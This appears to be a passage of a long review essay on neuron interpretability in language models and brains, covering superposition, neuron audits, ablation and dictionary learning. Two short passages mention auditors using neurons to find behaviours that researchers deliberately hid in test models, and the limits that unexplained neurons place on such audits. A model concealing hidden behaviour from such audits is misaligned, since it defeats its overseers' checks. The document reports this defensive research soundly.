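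In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for selective and mixed neurons in Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French, they trained classifiers that used the activations of only k neurons, for different values of k. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using many, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for that property.

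"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports a neuron that responded to French text, along with other seemingly dedicated neurons for the language or type of a passage, mostly in the middle layers. In the early layers, neurons responded to many unrelated words and phrases, and the model represented a compound such as "social security" with several of them together. Suppose one neuron responds to "social security" and fifty other phrases, and a second responds to "social security" and fifty different ones. Neither neuron identifies the phrase on its own, but only "social security" activates both. A classifier that reads one neuron at a time would miss this code, and a person who read each neuron's top passages would see only unrelated text.

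In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to automatically label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation marked at each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each word of other passages. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

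Most descriptions scored poorly. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variation. Those scores were based on both random passages and passages that excited the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only 0.2 per cent of neurons scored above 0.7. A low score can mean that the neuron responds to a mixture, but it can also mean that GPT-4 described a coherent neuron poorly, or that it could not predict the neuron's responses from a good description.

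### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, an author of both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 XL study, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. On 15 October 2026, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. In it, he disputes the third step of the argument for dictionary learning, that many neurons respond to mixtures. He thinks researchers mistook several ordinary problems for superposition, and that most neurons have a meaning people can find.

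The essay's main example is neuron 4e:55. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, and round shapes suppress it. These extra cases are the best evidence for the V-shape explanation, because we would not expect a neuron that detects cats and cars to respond to a pool table.

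The older description is compatible with the V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata said in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. It is less clear how a V accounts for the furry legs that Olah and colleagues described. A full test would use the standard that Gale and colleagues applied to the monarch unit, measuring how many V-shaped things fail to activate the neuron and how many of its activations involve no V.

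Cammarata extends the reading to other neurons. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes the essay at length, includes his claim that more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If so, the connections from the car neuron to the supposed dog neurons may carry information about which way the car is facing, which would give the best early evidence for superposition another explanation.

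Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the result look worse. In networks with the same size and training data but later design improvements, he found 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. This is a good argument against the version of superposition in which networks mix concepts simply because they have too few neurons. If that version were right, a better design with no more neurons should not remove the mixing. The strength of the argument depends on what counts as easy to interpret.

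### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to things without an obvious common property, and Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as the explanation for most of them. During training, a neuron first comes to respond to one pattern, then to related patterns, then to things related to those. One language neuron responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and later still to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated, although each step follows from the one before.

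Under superposition, a neuron's meanings can be arbitrary so long as they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization they form a chain of associations that should grow across versions of the network saved during training. But a clever enough reader can find a chain between almost any two things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, then links them by noting that all are made in Italy. Correct descriptions of this kind look the same as coincidental ones. A fair test has to measure whether the description predicts responses to new inputs, and whether people find links just as often in random groups of inputs.

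Sometimes anyone can check what links a neuron's seemingly unrelated inputs. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of random-looking characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses revealed words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr". An automatic labeller reading the raw text in 2023 would probably have described the neuron as mixed.

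Even where the chain is real, anyone who sees the "iy" neuron active still has to look at the text to learn whether it contains "diy" or "do it yourself". Cammarata accepts this ambiguity and suggests treating such a unit as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He also now thinks of neurons less as detectors than as gates that let some signals through and block others.

### Neuron poles and the audits

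Cammarata's audits of recent language models judge each side of a neuron separately. In the models of the Qwen3 family, made by Alibaba, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x, after a smooth function has squashed one of them:

activation = swish(g·x) × (u·x), where swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first factor works as a gate. It is close to zero when g·x is well below zero and close to g·x when g·x is large and positive. The second factor can have either sign. For example, if g·x is 5, the activation is about 9.9 when u·x is 2 and about −9.9 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −5, the activation stays near zero in both cases. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of weights, w, by its activation and adds the result to the information passing through the model, so a negative activation has the opposite effect to a positive one.

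A neuron pole is one of these two sides. Like the sentiment neuron, a neuron may respond to different things on each side, much as the V4 neurons that Karantzas and colleagues recorded were excited by some images and suppressed by others. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

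He also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. In a random sample of 500 neurons, about 70 per cent had one main meaning. Hindustan Times compares this with the 1.7 per cent figure from 2023, but the two studies addressed different questions.

| Audit | Sample | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | A short description predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7 per cent |
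| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70 per cent |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Poles of Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90 per cent |

GPT-4 had to predict from a description how active each neuron would be at each word, and it failed if the description was vague or missed some of the neuron's responses. Even a neuron with one main meaning can fail that test. The "pr" neuron, for instance, would score poorly if the description did not mention web addresses. A sample of 500 gives a margin of only about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. Better tools and the easier standard each explain part of it, but the published figures do not separate their effects. Separating them would require scoring the new descriptions by the old method on the same GPT-2 XL neurons.

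The Qwen3-32B figure also comes from a newer, larger model and counts poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron that responds to one thing on its positive side and something unrelated on its negative side has two clean poles, but an auditor of whole neurons might call it mixed. If the two sides of each neuron were independent and 90 per cent of poles had one job, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one job on each side. *I Can See Everything* is favourable to the essay overall, but warns that nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

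### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the Pythia study, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his view that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Much of the dispute depends on this definition. Barez and colleagues, in a survey published a month after the essay, still present superposition as a reason why neurons respond to unrelated concepts. They would call a neuron a "blue" neuron if it is strongly active for the word "blue", stays close to zero otherwise, and, when researchers change it, pushes the model's output towards or away from blue. The "iy" neuron fails the second condition, but in Cammarata's audits it could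 count as a neuron with one job and some offshoots.

Nanda also doubts that a reader can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed shapes might mean something different in combination with another neuron, as the early-layer neurons for "social security" do. Scale makes this harder. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that Cammarata does not yet understand amount to between 65,000 and 130,000. That would not matter for many uses, but it could matter for a safety audit that tries to rule out a hidden behaviour, because the auditor would have to examine the unexplained poles next.

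Christopher Potts, a computational linguist at Stanford, objected on grounds of rigour. Cammarata himself describes the language-model audits as preliminary, and his most optimistic claim, that reading neurons may be most of what interpretability needs, as highly speculative. The audits' figures also depend on how strong a response must be to count. Weak responses may not be noise, since in monkey V1 they carried a large part of the information about an image.

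Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper Goodfire had promised, on 10 November. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. As well as looking at top inputs, they work out which parts of the network drive a neuron's important activations and what effect those activations have. They then group these cases into modes, so a neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also compare neurons with random directions, a control needed when looking for common themes, and test whether descriptions written by AI agents can predict activations. The paper answers much of the objection about rigour but not the one about definitions, since a reader must still decide whether a neuron with a rare second mode has a single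 meaning.

### Judging a neuron by its output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, 2026) shifts the question from what activates a neuron to what the neuron adds to the model's output. Because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same weights w, its effect may be simpler than its list of triggers. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron looks mixed when judged by its inputs, which include computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple.

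In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some passages and an unrelated one in others, so this does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have a single meaning. The result does suggest that a reader who knows the context can usually say what a neuron is doing there.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons for safety tasks in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing these neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in test models. These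 uses need no extra training, which is a large part of the appeal of reading neurons directly.

### From single neurons to circuits

Naming every neuron would not explain how neurons work together to produce an answer. Head Topics attributes this objection to Nanda, while other coverage attributes it to the researcher Jacob Hilton. One response is to trace circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a particular computation, directly in neurons. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce and their collaborators had begun this work before Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents, and they use gradients to trace which neurons an answer depends on. For questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital,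 they found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step, and could steer the answer by changing them.

Small groups of neurons account for only part of what a model does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that support the same computation, with no behaviours chosen in advance. It found thousands of groups, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons within one layer passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. On the other prompts, the computation may involve more neurons, several layers at once, or groups that the method missed.

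Cammarata's essay describes a circuit in Qwen3-32B, which answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Cammarata removed a group of 18 neurons connected with the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much such a demonstration proves. He ran similar experiments on four smaller models but did not test those 18 neurons. In each experiment, he took a group of 12 neurons and measured the effect of all 4,096 possible subsets.

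His first experiment shows how a group of neurons can look meaningful when it is not. A small Qwen model had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations on other questions also had no effect. The activations were almost the same whatever the question, so the group showed no sign of encoding knowledge about a particular capital. The model had come to depend on a nearly constant signal. Comparison with random neurons, the control in the *Lion King* demonstration, cannot detect this.

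The second experiment, which came closer to the essay's riddle, used questions that need two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz asked three models these questions, then set 12 neurons to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step (Simba, in this example). This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did. All 12 neurons were rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that switched the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer.

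These groups were more specific than the ones for capitals, since the same neurons had only a small effect on other two-step questions. They were still only partly specific, because copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably. Some of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

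## What a network gains and loses by being selective

A code with one neuron per concept would be easier for a person to read than the groups of neurons that Yavuz studied, but it would reduce a network's capacity and flexibility. Sharing neurons heavily among concepts causes interference and uses more energy. Theorists have worked out much of this tradeoff mathematically, and experimenters have tested parts of it by removing selective units from networks and by training networks to be more or less selective.

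### What 100 units can represent

A local code with 100 on/off units has 100 patterns, one for each unit. If exactly ten units are active at a time, the number of patterns is

C(100, 10) = 100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

If any combination of 100 neurons can be active, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of bits a pattern can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns.

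| | One unit active | Ten units active | Any number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Bits per pattern | 6.6 | 44 | 100 |
| Average number of active units | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Bits per active unit | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Share of active units that two random patterns have in common | 0 | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

A neuron uses energy for each impulse, so the number of bits per active unit is a rough measure of efficiency. The local code carries the most bits per active unit, but it would need 17 trillion units to match the capacity of the code with ten active units. The extra capacity of the dense code is rarely useful, because the code with ten active units already has more than 500 million patterns for each of the roughly 30,000 kinds of object an adult might recognize.

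Overlap between patterns causes interference. Suppose a readout unit, which adds up weighted inputs from 100 units, learns to respond to a new item by strengthening its connections from the units active for that item. Its response to every other item rises in proportion to the number of active units the two items share. On average, the response to another item rises a tenth as much as the response to the new one if each item activates ten units, and half as much if each activates 50. Fast learning in a densely coded network can therefore overwrite old memories. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) credits David Marr's 1971 work with the idea that the hippocampus uses a very sparse code to prevent this. Artificial networks may gain capacity by allowing some interference. Small test models described on the Transformer Circuits Thread,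 a series of interpretability articles, store more features than they have neurons if each feature is rarely present.

Overlap also causes trouble when several items are present at once. Suppose a network of 100 units represents 1,000 items with random patterns, and five of the items are present together. With ten active units per item, the five switch on about 41 units, and the chance that these include all ten units of a given absent item is about one in 15,000. With 50 active units per item, the five switch on about 97 units, and about 120 absent items would seem to be present too.

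A code can also be too sparse. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains why for the part of the fly's brain that learns about odours, which has about 2,000 cells of the relevant kind. With one cell per odour, the fly could represent at most 2,000 odours and would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond. The fly also has to treat slightly different whiffs as the same odour, which overlapping patterns help it do. In models, responses vary more from one trial to the next when fewer than 10 per cent of the cells respond. Földiák's case for a sparse code in the cortex relies on a similar compromise.

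### Why mixing helps

Selective units limit what a simple readout can compute. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose one unit outputs a, another outputs b, and a readout unit fires if w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold θ. This readout cannot compute XOR, whatever its weights and threshold. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when only a or only b is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the readout also fires when both inputs are 1.

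A third unit that outputs ab, and so is active only when both are 1, solves the problem.

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A unit that output a + b would not help, because any weighted sum that included it could be written with a and b alone. The mixing has to be nonlinear, meaning that the unit's response to the combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. A readout can perform 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no tasks on the four inputs with units for a and b only, and all 16 with the ab unit added.

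Miller and Fusi (2013) apply the same reasoning to a memory task. A cue picture, A or B, comes before a second picture, A′ or B′, and a readout neuron must respond only to the matching pairs, A with A′ and B with B′. Neurons that each encode one picture cannot drive this readout, but adding one neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only when the cue was A is enough.

The ab unit depends on two variables, so a neuroscientist would say it has mixed selectivity. It is also the most selective of the three units by lifetime sparseness, because it responds to one input in four and the others respond to two in four. So a neuron can be mixed with respect to the experimenter's variables and still respond to very few inputs. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports real neurons of this kind. The animals had to choose left or right by combining a remembered cue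 with what they were seeing, and the rewarded side was the XOR of the two. Some neurons responded to a single type of trial, and a relatively small number of them represented the rewarded side accurately.

A network could make every task possible by giving each combination of variables its own unit, but each new variable multiplies the number of units needed. Ten yes-or-no variables would need 1,024 units.

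### Mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex

Miller and Fusi reported evidence that mixing brings this advantage in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps hold things in mind and apply rules. It comes from 237 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw two objects in turn, drawn from a set of four, and had to remember them and their order. In some blocks of trials it then judged whether a new sequence matched the first, and in others it looked at the two remembered objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test make 24 conditions.

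The researchers estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible yes-or-no classifications of the 24 conditions a linear readout could make. If a readout can make N, then log₂ N estimates the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of axes needed to locate the 24 activity patterns. In the delay after the second object, the dimensionality of the recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 as the population grew. Simulated neurons that each followed a single variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 classifications. For populations larger than 237, the researchers made extra neurons by swapping the object labels on recorded ones, so the figure of 24 assumes that unrecorded neurons behave much like recorded ones.

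A set of neurons that each responded to just one condition would also give 24 dimensions. The researchers ruled out this explanation by checking that the activity was fairly dense and that the sparsest responses contributed little.

They also showed that a population can carry information about a variable even when none of its neurons is selective for that variable by the standard definition. They added noise that gave each neuron the same average response to both kinds of test while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A decoder that read the whole population could still identify which test the monkey was doing.

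The monkeys' mistakes in the recall task link dimensionality to behaviour. On correct trials the dimensionality was close to 12, the number of task conditions, and on error trials it fell significantly. Yet the decoder identified both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the memory of the objects was intact. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials almost disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but remained when they removed the linear part instead. The drop was therefore in the nonlinear mixing. Its link to the mistakes is a correlation, however, and something else, such as a distraction, could have both disrupted the mixing and caused the mistake.

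Later recordings cast doubt on the extent of such mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compared the prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex, another area involved in cognitive tasks, and found only limited nonlinear mixing in either, though more in the prefrontal cortex. If most neurons there respond to single variables or simple sums of them, the extra dimensions must come from a minority of neurons.

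Mixing can also make a code more reliable for the same energy. Two units that output the bits a and b use all four possible patterns (00, 10, 01 and 11), so if noise flips one unit, the result looks like a different input. Duplicating both units exposes the error but requires four units, with two active on average. Adding one unit that outputs a XOR b also exposes it, and requires only three units, with 1.5 active on average. By one theoretical estimate, nonlinear mixed codes need as little as half the energy of pure codes for the same reliability. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* connects this benefit to the flexible readout described above. It also notes that random connections between neurons produce mixed codes without learning, though these codes need many more neurons than well-designed ones. Learning rules like those in the cortex can raise the amount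 of mixing to the levels that experimenters observe.

### Telling inputs apart and treating them alike

Mixed units are flexible, but they generalize less well. Suppose a network has one unit for each combination of a and b, and a readout learns to fire when a is 1, but only from examples in which b is 0. The readout strengthens its connection from the unit for "a without b". When a and b later occur together, a different unit is active, and the readout's connection from that unit has not been strengthened. If the network instead had one unit for a and another for b, the readout would respond correctly without more training, because the unit for a is active in both cases.

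Theorists have studied this trade-off in models with a middle layer of randomly connected neurons. Each neuron takes a random weighted sum of the inputs and responds nonlinearly, so it usually responds to a combination, such as a stimulus in a particular context. The trade-off depends on the share of inputs that activates each neuron. When that share is very small, the layer separates similar inputs well, but it also separates noisy versions of the same input, which the network should treat alike.

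The best level of sparsity depends on the task. Classical theories of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, assumed that its job was to tell random stimuli apart and concluded that its input layer should be sparse. In more recent theory, the best code for continuous transformations, such as those needed for smooth movement, is substantially denser.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes two models of how neurons might respond to colour, shape and the XOR of the two. In the first, neurons mix all three at random, which makes every combination easy to distinguish but generalizes poorly to new cases. In the second, neurons respond only to what the current task requires, which generalizes well but separates fewer combinations. The second model follows a suggestion that prefrontal neurons adjust their selectivity to current demands. If so, a neuron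 that looks mixed early in training may look selective later, and a label given at either stage would apply only to that stage.

### Holding several things in mind

Short-term memory pushes a network toward selectivity, because items held together can blend into an ambiguous pattern. For example, an otter and an eagle together activated the same units as a penguin and a bat. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. Here "superposition" means that several items are active at once, whereas interpretability researchers usually use it to mean that several features share the same neurons.

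Jeffrey Bowers had defended local codes in the brain, and he and his colleagues tested whether this problem could explain selective neurons. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) reports that a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, developed units for single letters and single words when it had to hold several words at once. It developed more of these units when it had to hold more words.

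Bowers and colleagues followed this up with a network of 200 hidden units and an artificial vocabulary. Each word combined one of ten beginnings, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings, giving 1,000 possible words. They trained the network on 30 or 300 of these words, singly or in lists of up to nine that it had to repeat in order, and tested it on words it had never seen.

| Training | New words, after training on 30 | New words, after training on 300 | Letter-selective units |
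|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 59 per cent correct | 98 per cent correct | None |
| Lists of words | Very poor | Excellent | Only after training on 300 |

To count as selective, a unit had to respond more to every word containing a letter than to any word without it. Its score is the gap between its weakest response to a word with the letter and its strongest response to a word without it, so one exception disqualifies the unit. This test is much stricter than the class selectivity index, which compares averages. Activations run from 0 to 1. With a minimum gap of 0.1, the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary had 33 selective units covering 23 of the 30 letters. With a minimum gap of 0.5, it had selective units for 14 letters. Five further runs gave the same pattern, and no other training condition produced any such units.

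Bowers and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network resolves ambiguous blends. With 30 words, it can settle on whichever familiar words best fit the blend, but this bias makes it turn new words into familiar ones. With 300 words, too many combinations of familiar words fit the same blend, so the bias no longer works and the network learns separate units for letters, which let it recall new words. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that generalization needs densely distributed codes, but it is less surprising when compared with the codes for animals. Each unit is local for a letter, but each word activates several units, so the code for words is sparse and shared. The network can therefore reuse its letter units for new words, just as the otter's code reuses the penguin's swimming unit.

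The selective units mattered to the network, but to different degrees. Removing a unit that responded positively to a letter made the network fail on about a quarter of the words with that letter and almost no other words. Two of these units responded to the letter i. Removing the one with a selectivity of 0.99 did not hurt performance, while removing the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing i. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since the network can lose a unit if another does the same job.

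Networks can also develop selective units without holding several items at once. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, Bowers (2017) points to deep networks that develop them from items shown one at a time. He also cites an early network that formed interpretable units with a bell-shaped activation function but not with the more usual S-shaped one. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) looked for another cause. They trained networks to link random inputs to random outputs in 36 conditions of varying difficulty and found no selective units. Mapping ten related random inputs to one output also produced none. Photographs of faces did produce selective units, but only when several photographs shared one output. Vankov and Bowers concluded that nobody yet has a good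 account of the conditions that make networks selective.

### Removing selective units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues asked whether the most selective units in image networks are also the most important. They fixed one unit's output at zero, which is called ablation, and measured how much worse the network performed. They repeated this for the units of three networks, one each for classifying handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the large ImageNet collection.

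A unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing the less selective units did more harm, mostly in the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest.

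The same experiments linked reliance on single units to memorization. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. As the researchers removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and correct labels, the five that did best on new pictures were also more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activity, made networks more robust to ablation. It also lowered the class selectivity of their units while raising the information each unit carried about the classes overall.

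*Selectivity considered harmful* surveys other ablation studies, whose results conflict. Removing a class-selective unit can reduce accuracy on particular classes while raising it on others, so total accuracy can hide the damage. Removing language-model units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, while removing the sentiment neuron had unclear effects. Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it uses, but it cannot show whether the network would have done as well if it had never learned selective units.

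### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos tested this in the same paper by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

Class selectivity is averaged over every unit in a layer and then over every layer except the output. A negative α penalizes class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Each setting was used to train 20 networks with different random starting points.

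Networks often did as well with much less selectivity, and one did better. ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, normally had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. With a moderate penalty on selectivity, the average fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and declined below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

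Rewarding selectivity did harm at every strength tested. Even the smallest reward significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25 per cent.

A network might have avoided the penalty by moving its class information onto directions that combine several units, as in the rotated networks of Bau and colleagues. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the representations of penalized and ordinary networks, ignoring differences that a rotation could produce, and found that the two still differed. They also searched for the combination of units with the highest class selectivity, and found that this maximum fell as the penalty grew. The penalty had therefore reduced class selectivity in the layer as a whole. These results are for image classifiers, and it is an open question whether language models would behave the same way.

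### What class selectivity leaves out

These experiments are weaker evidence against selective units in general than their titles suggest, because a unit can be selective for something that is not a class. Suppose a unit responds only to red objects, which appear in 2 per cent of the pictures in every class. The unit is silent for 98 per cent of inputs, so its lifetime sparseness S is about 0.98. But its average activation is the same for every class, so its class selectivity is zero. Ranking units by class selectivity would put it among the least selective, and a penalty on class selectivity would not affect it.

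Units can also be selective without being sparse. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded class selectivity strongly enough to damage accuracy, most units were still active for at least 80 per cent of inputs. The reward had widened the gap between a unit's response to its top class and its responses to the others, but it had not made the unit respond to only a few inputs. So the harm came from tying units to classes, and the experiment does not show what would happen to a network that had to use few units at a time.

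An ablation study that the same paper cites suggests why the distinction matters. Removing the units most selective for edge orientation damaged image classification more than removing less selective ones. Edges occur in images of every class, and early layers need them to build other features. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* states that it did not measure selectivity for features and that its conclusions may not extend to it.

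Class labels also leave out the parts of objects, such as wheels. The argument for dictionary learning concerns whether units respond to such parts, which the class index cannot measure.

### Building selectivity into the network

Researchers have also tried to make language models easier to read by changing their design. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share of a total taken over the whole layer:

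output of neuron i = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

The function favours activity concentrated in a few neurons. Inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 become about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Four inputs of 4 become 1 each, because each gets a quarter of the total weight. A feature spread evenly over many neurons therefore loses strength, much as a unit in sparse coding is suppressed when other units match the input better.

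People could easily interpret a larger share of the neurons in models built this way. But the change also seemed to hide other features. The models rescale each layer's activity after applying the function, which can amplify faint patterns, so a feature could still pass through as small activations in many neurons. Anyone who looked only at the strong activations would miss such features and think the network was easier to interpret than it was.

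In 2025, OpenAI researchers limited a network's connections instead of its activity. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits that carried out simple tasks became small enough for people to follow, but the models became less capable as the weights became sparser.

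How much quality a network loses by being selective may depend on what the designer restricts. The Sparse Transformer of 2026 restricts activations, and it was easier to interpret than an ordinary model of matching quality. But approaches like this require training a new model, so they can't make the neurons of an existing model easier to interpret.

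## From mixed neurons to dictionary learning

Dictionary learning looks for more selective units in a trained network's activations, without changing the network. The mathematics comes from Olshausen and Field, but interpretability researchers apply it to neurons' activations instead of pixels. In the hypothesis about the cortex, the neurons' activations are themselves the sparse code of an image. Interpretability researchers assume that the neurons in the layer they study do not form such a code, and the sparse code exists only in their analysis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this "the reverse of how sparse coding is typically thought of in neuroscience".

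If most neurons in the cortex respond to most images, that counts against sparse coding there. In a language model, such broad responses are the usual reason for trying dictionary learning, so recordings of the neurons alone cannot refute the idea that the network has sparse features. It remains open whether the network has such features and whether dictionary learning finds them.

Neuroscientists could face the same problem. One hypothesis is that a brain area computes with a sparse code, then compresses that code to send it to other areas through a limited number of fibres. Someone who recorded only from those fibres would see mixed responses and would have to recover the sparse code from them.

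### Five features in two neurons

Superposition is the main reason to expect sparse features behind mixed neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent five features. One solution is to space the features' directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
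| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds positively to three of the five features: strongly to A and weakly to B and E. If A is French text, B is chess and E is recipes, it looks like a French neuron that sometimes responds to chess and recipes for no clear reason. But if each feature is rare, say present in one input in 100, neuron 1 is positive for about three inputs in 100, so it is polysemantic but still selective. In a wide layer that stores many thousands of features, each neuron would help represent many of them and could be active for most inputs.

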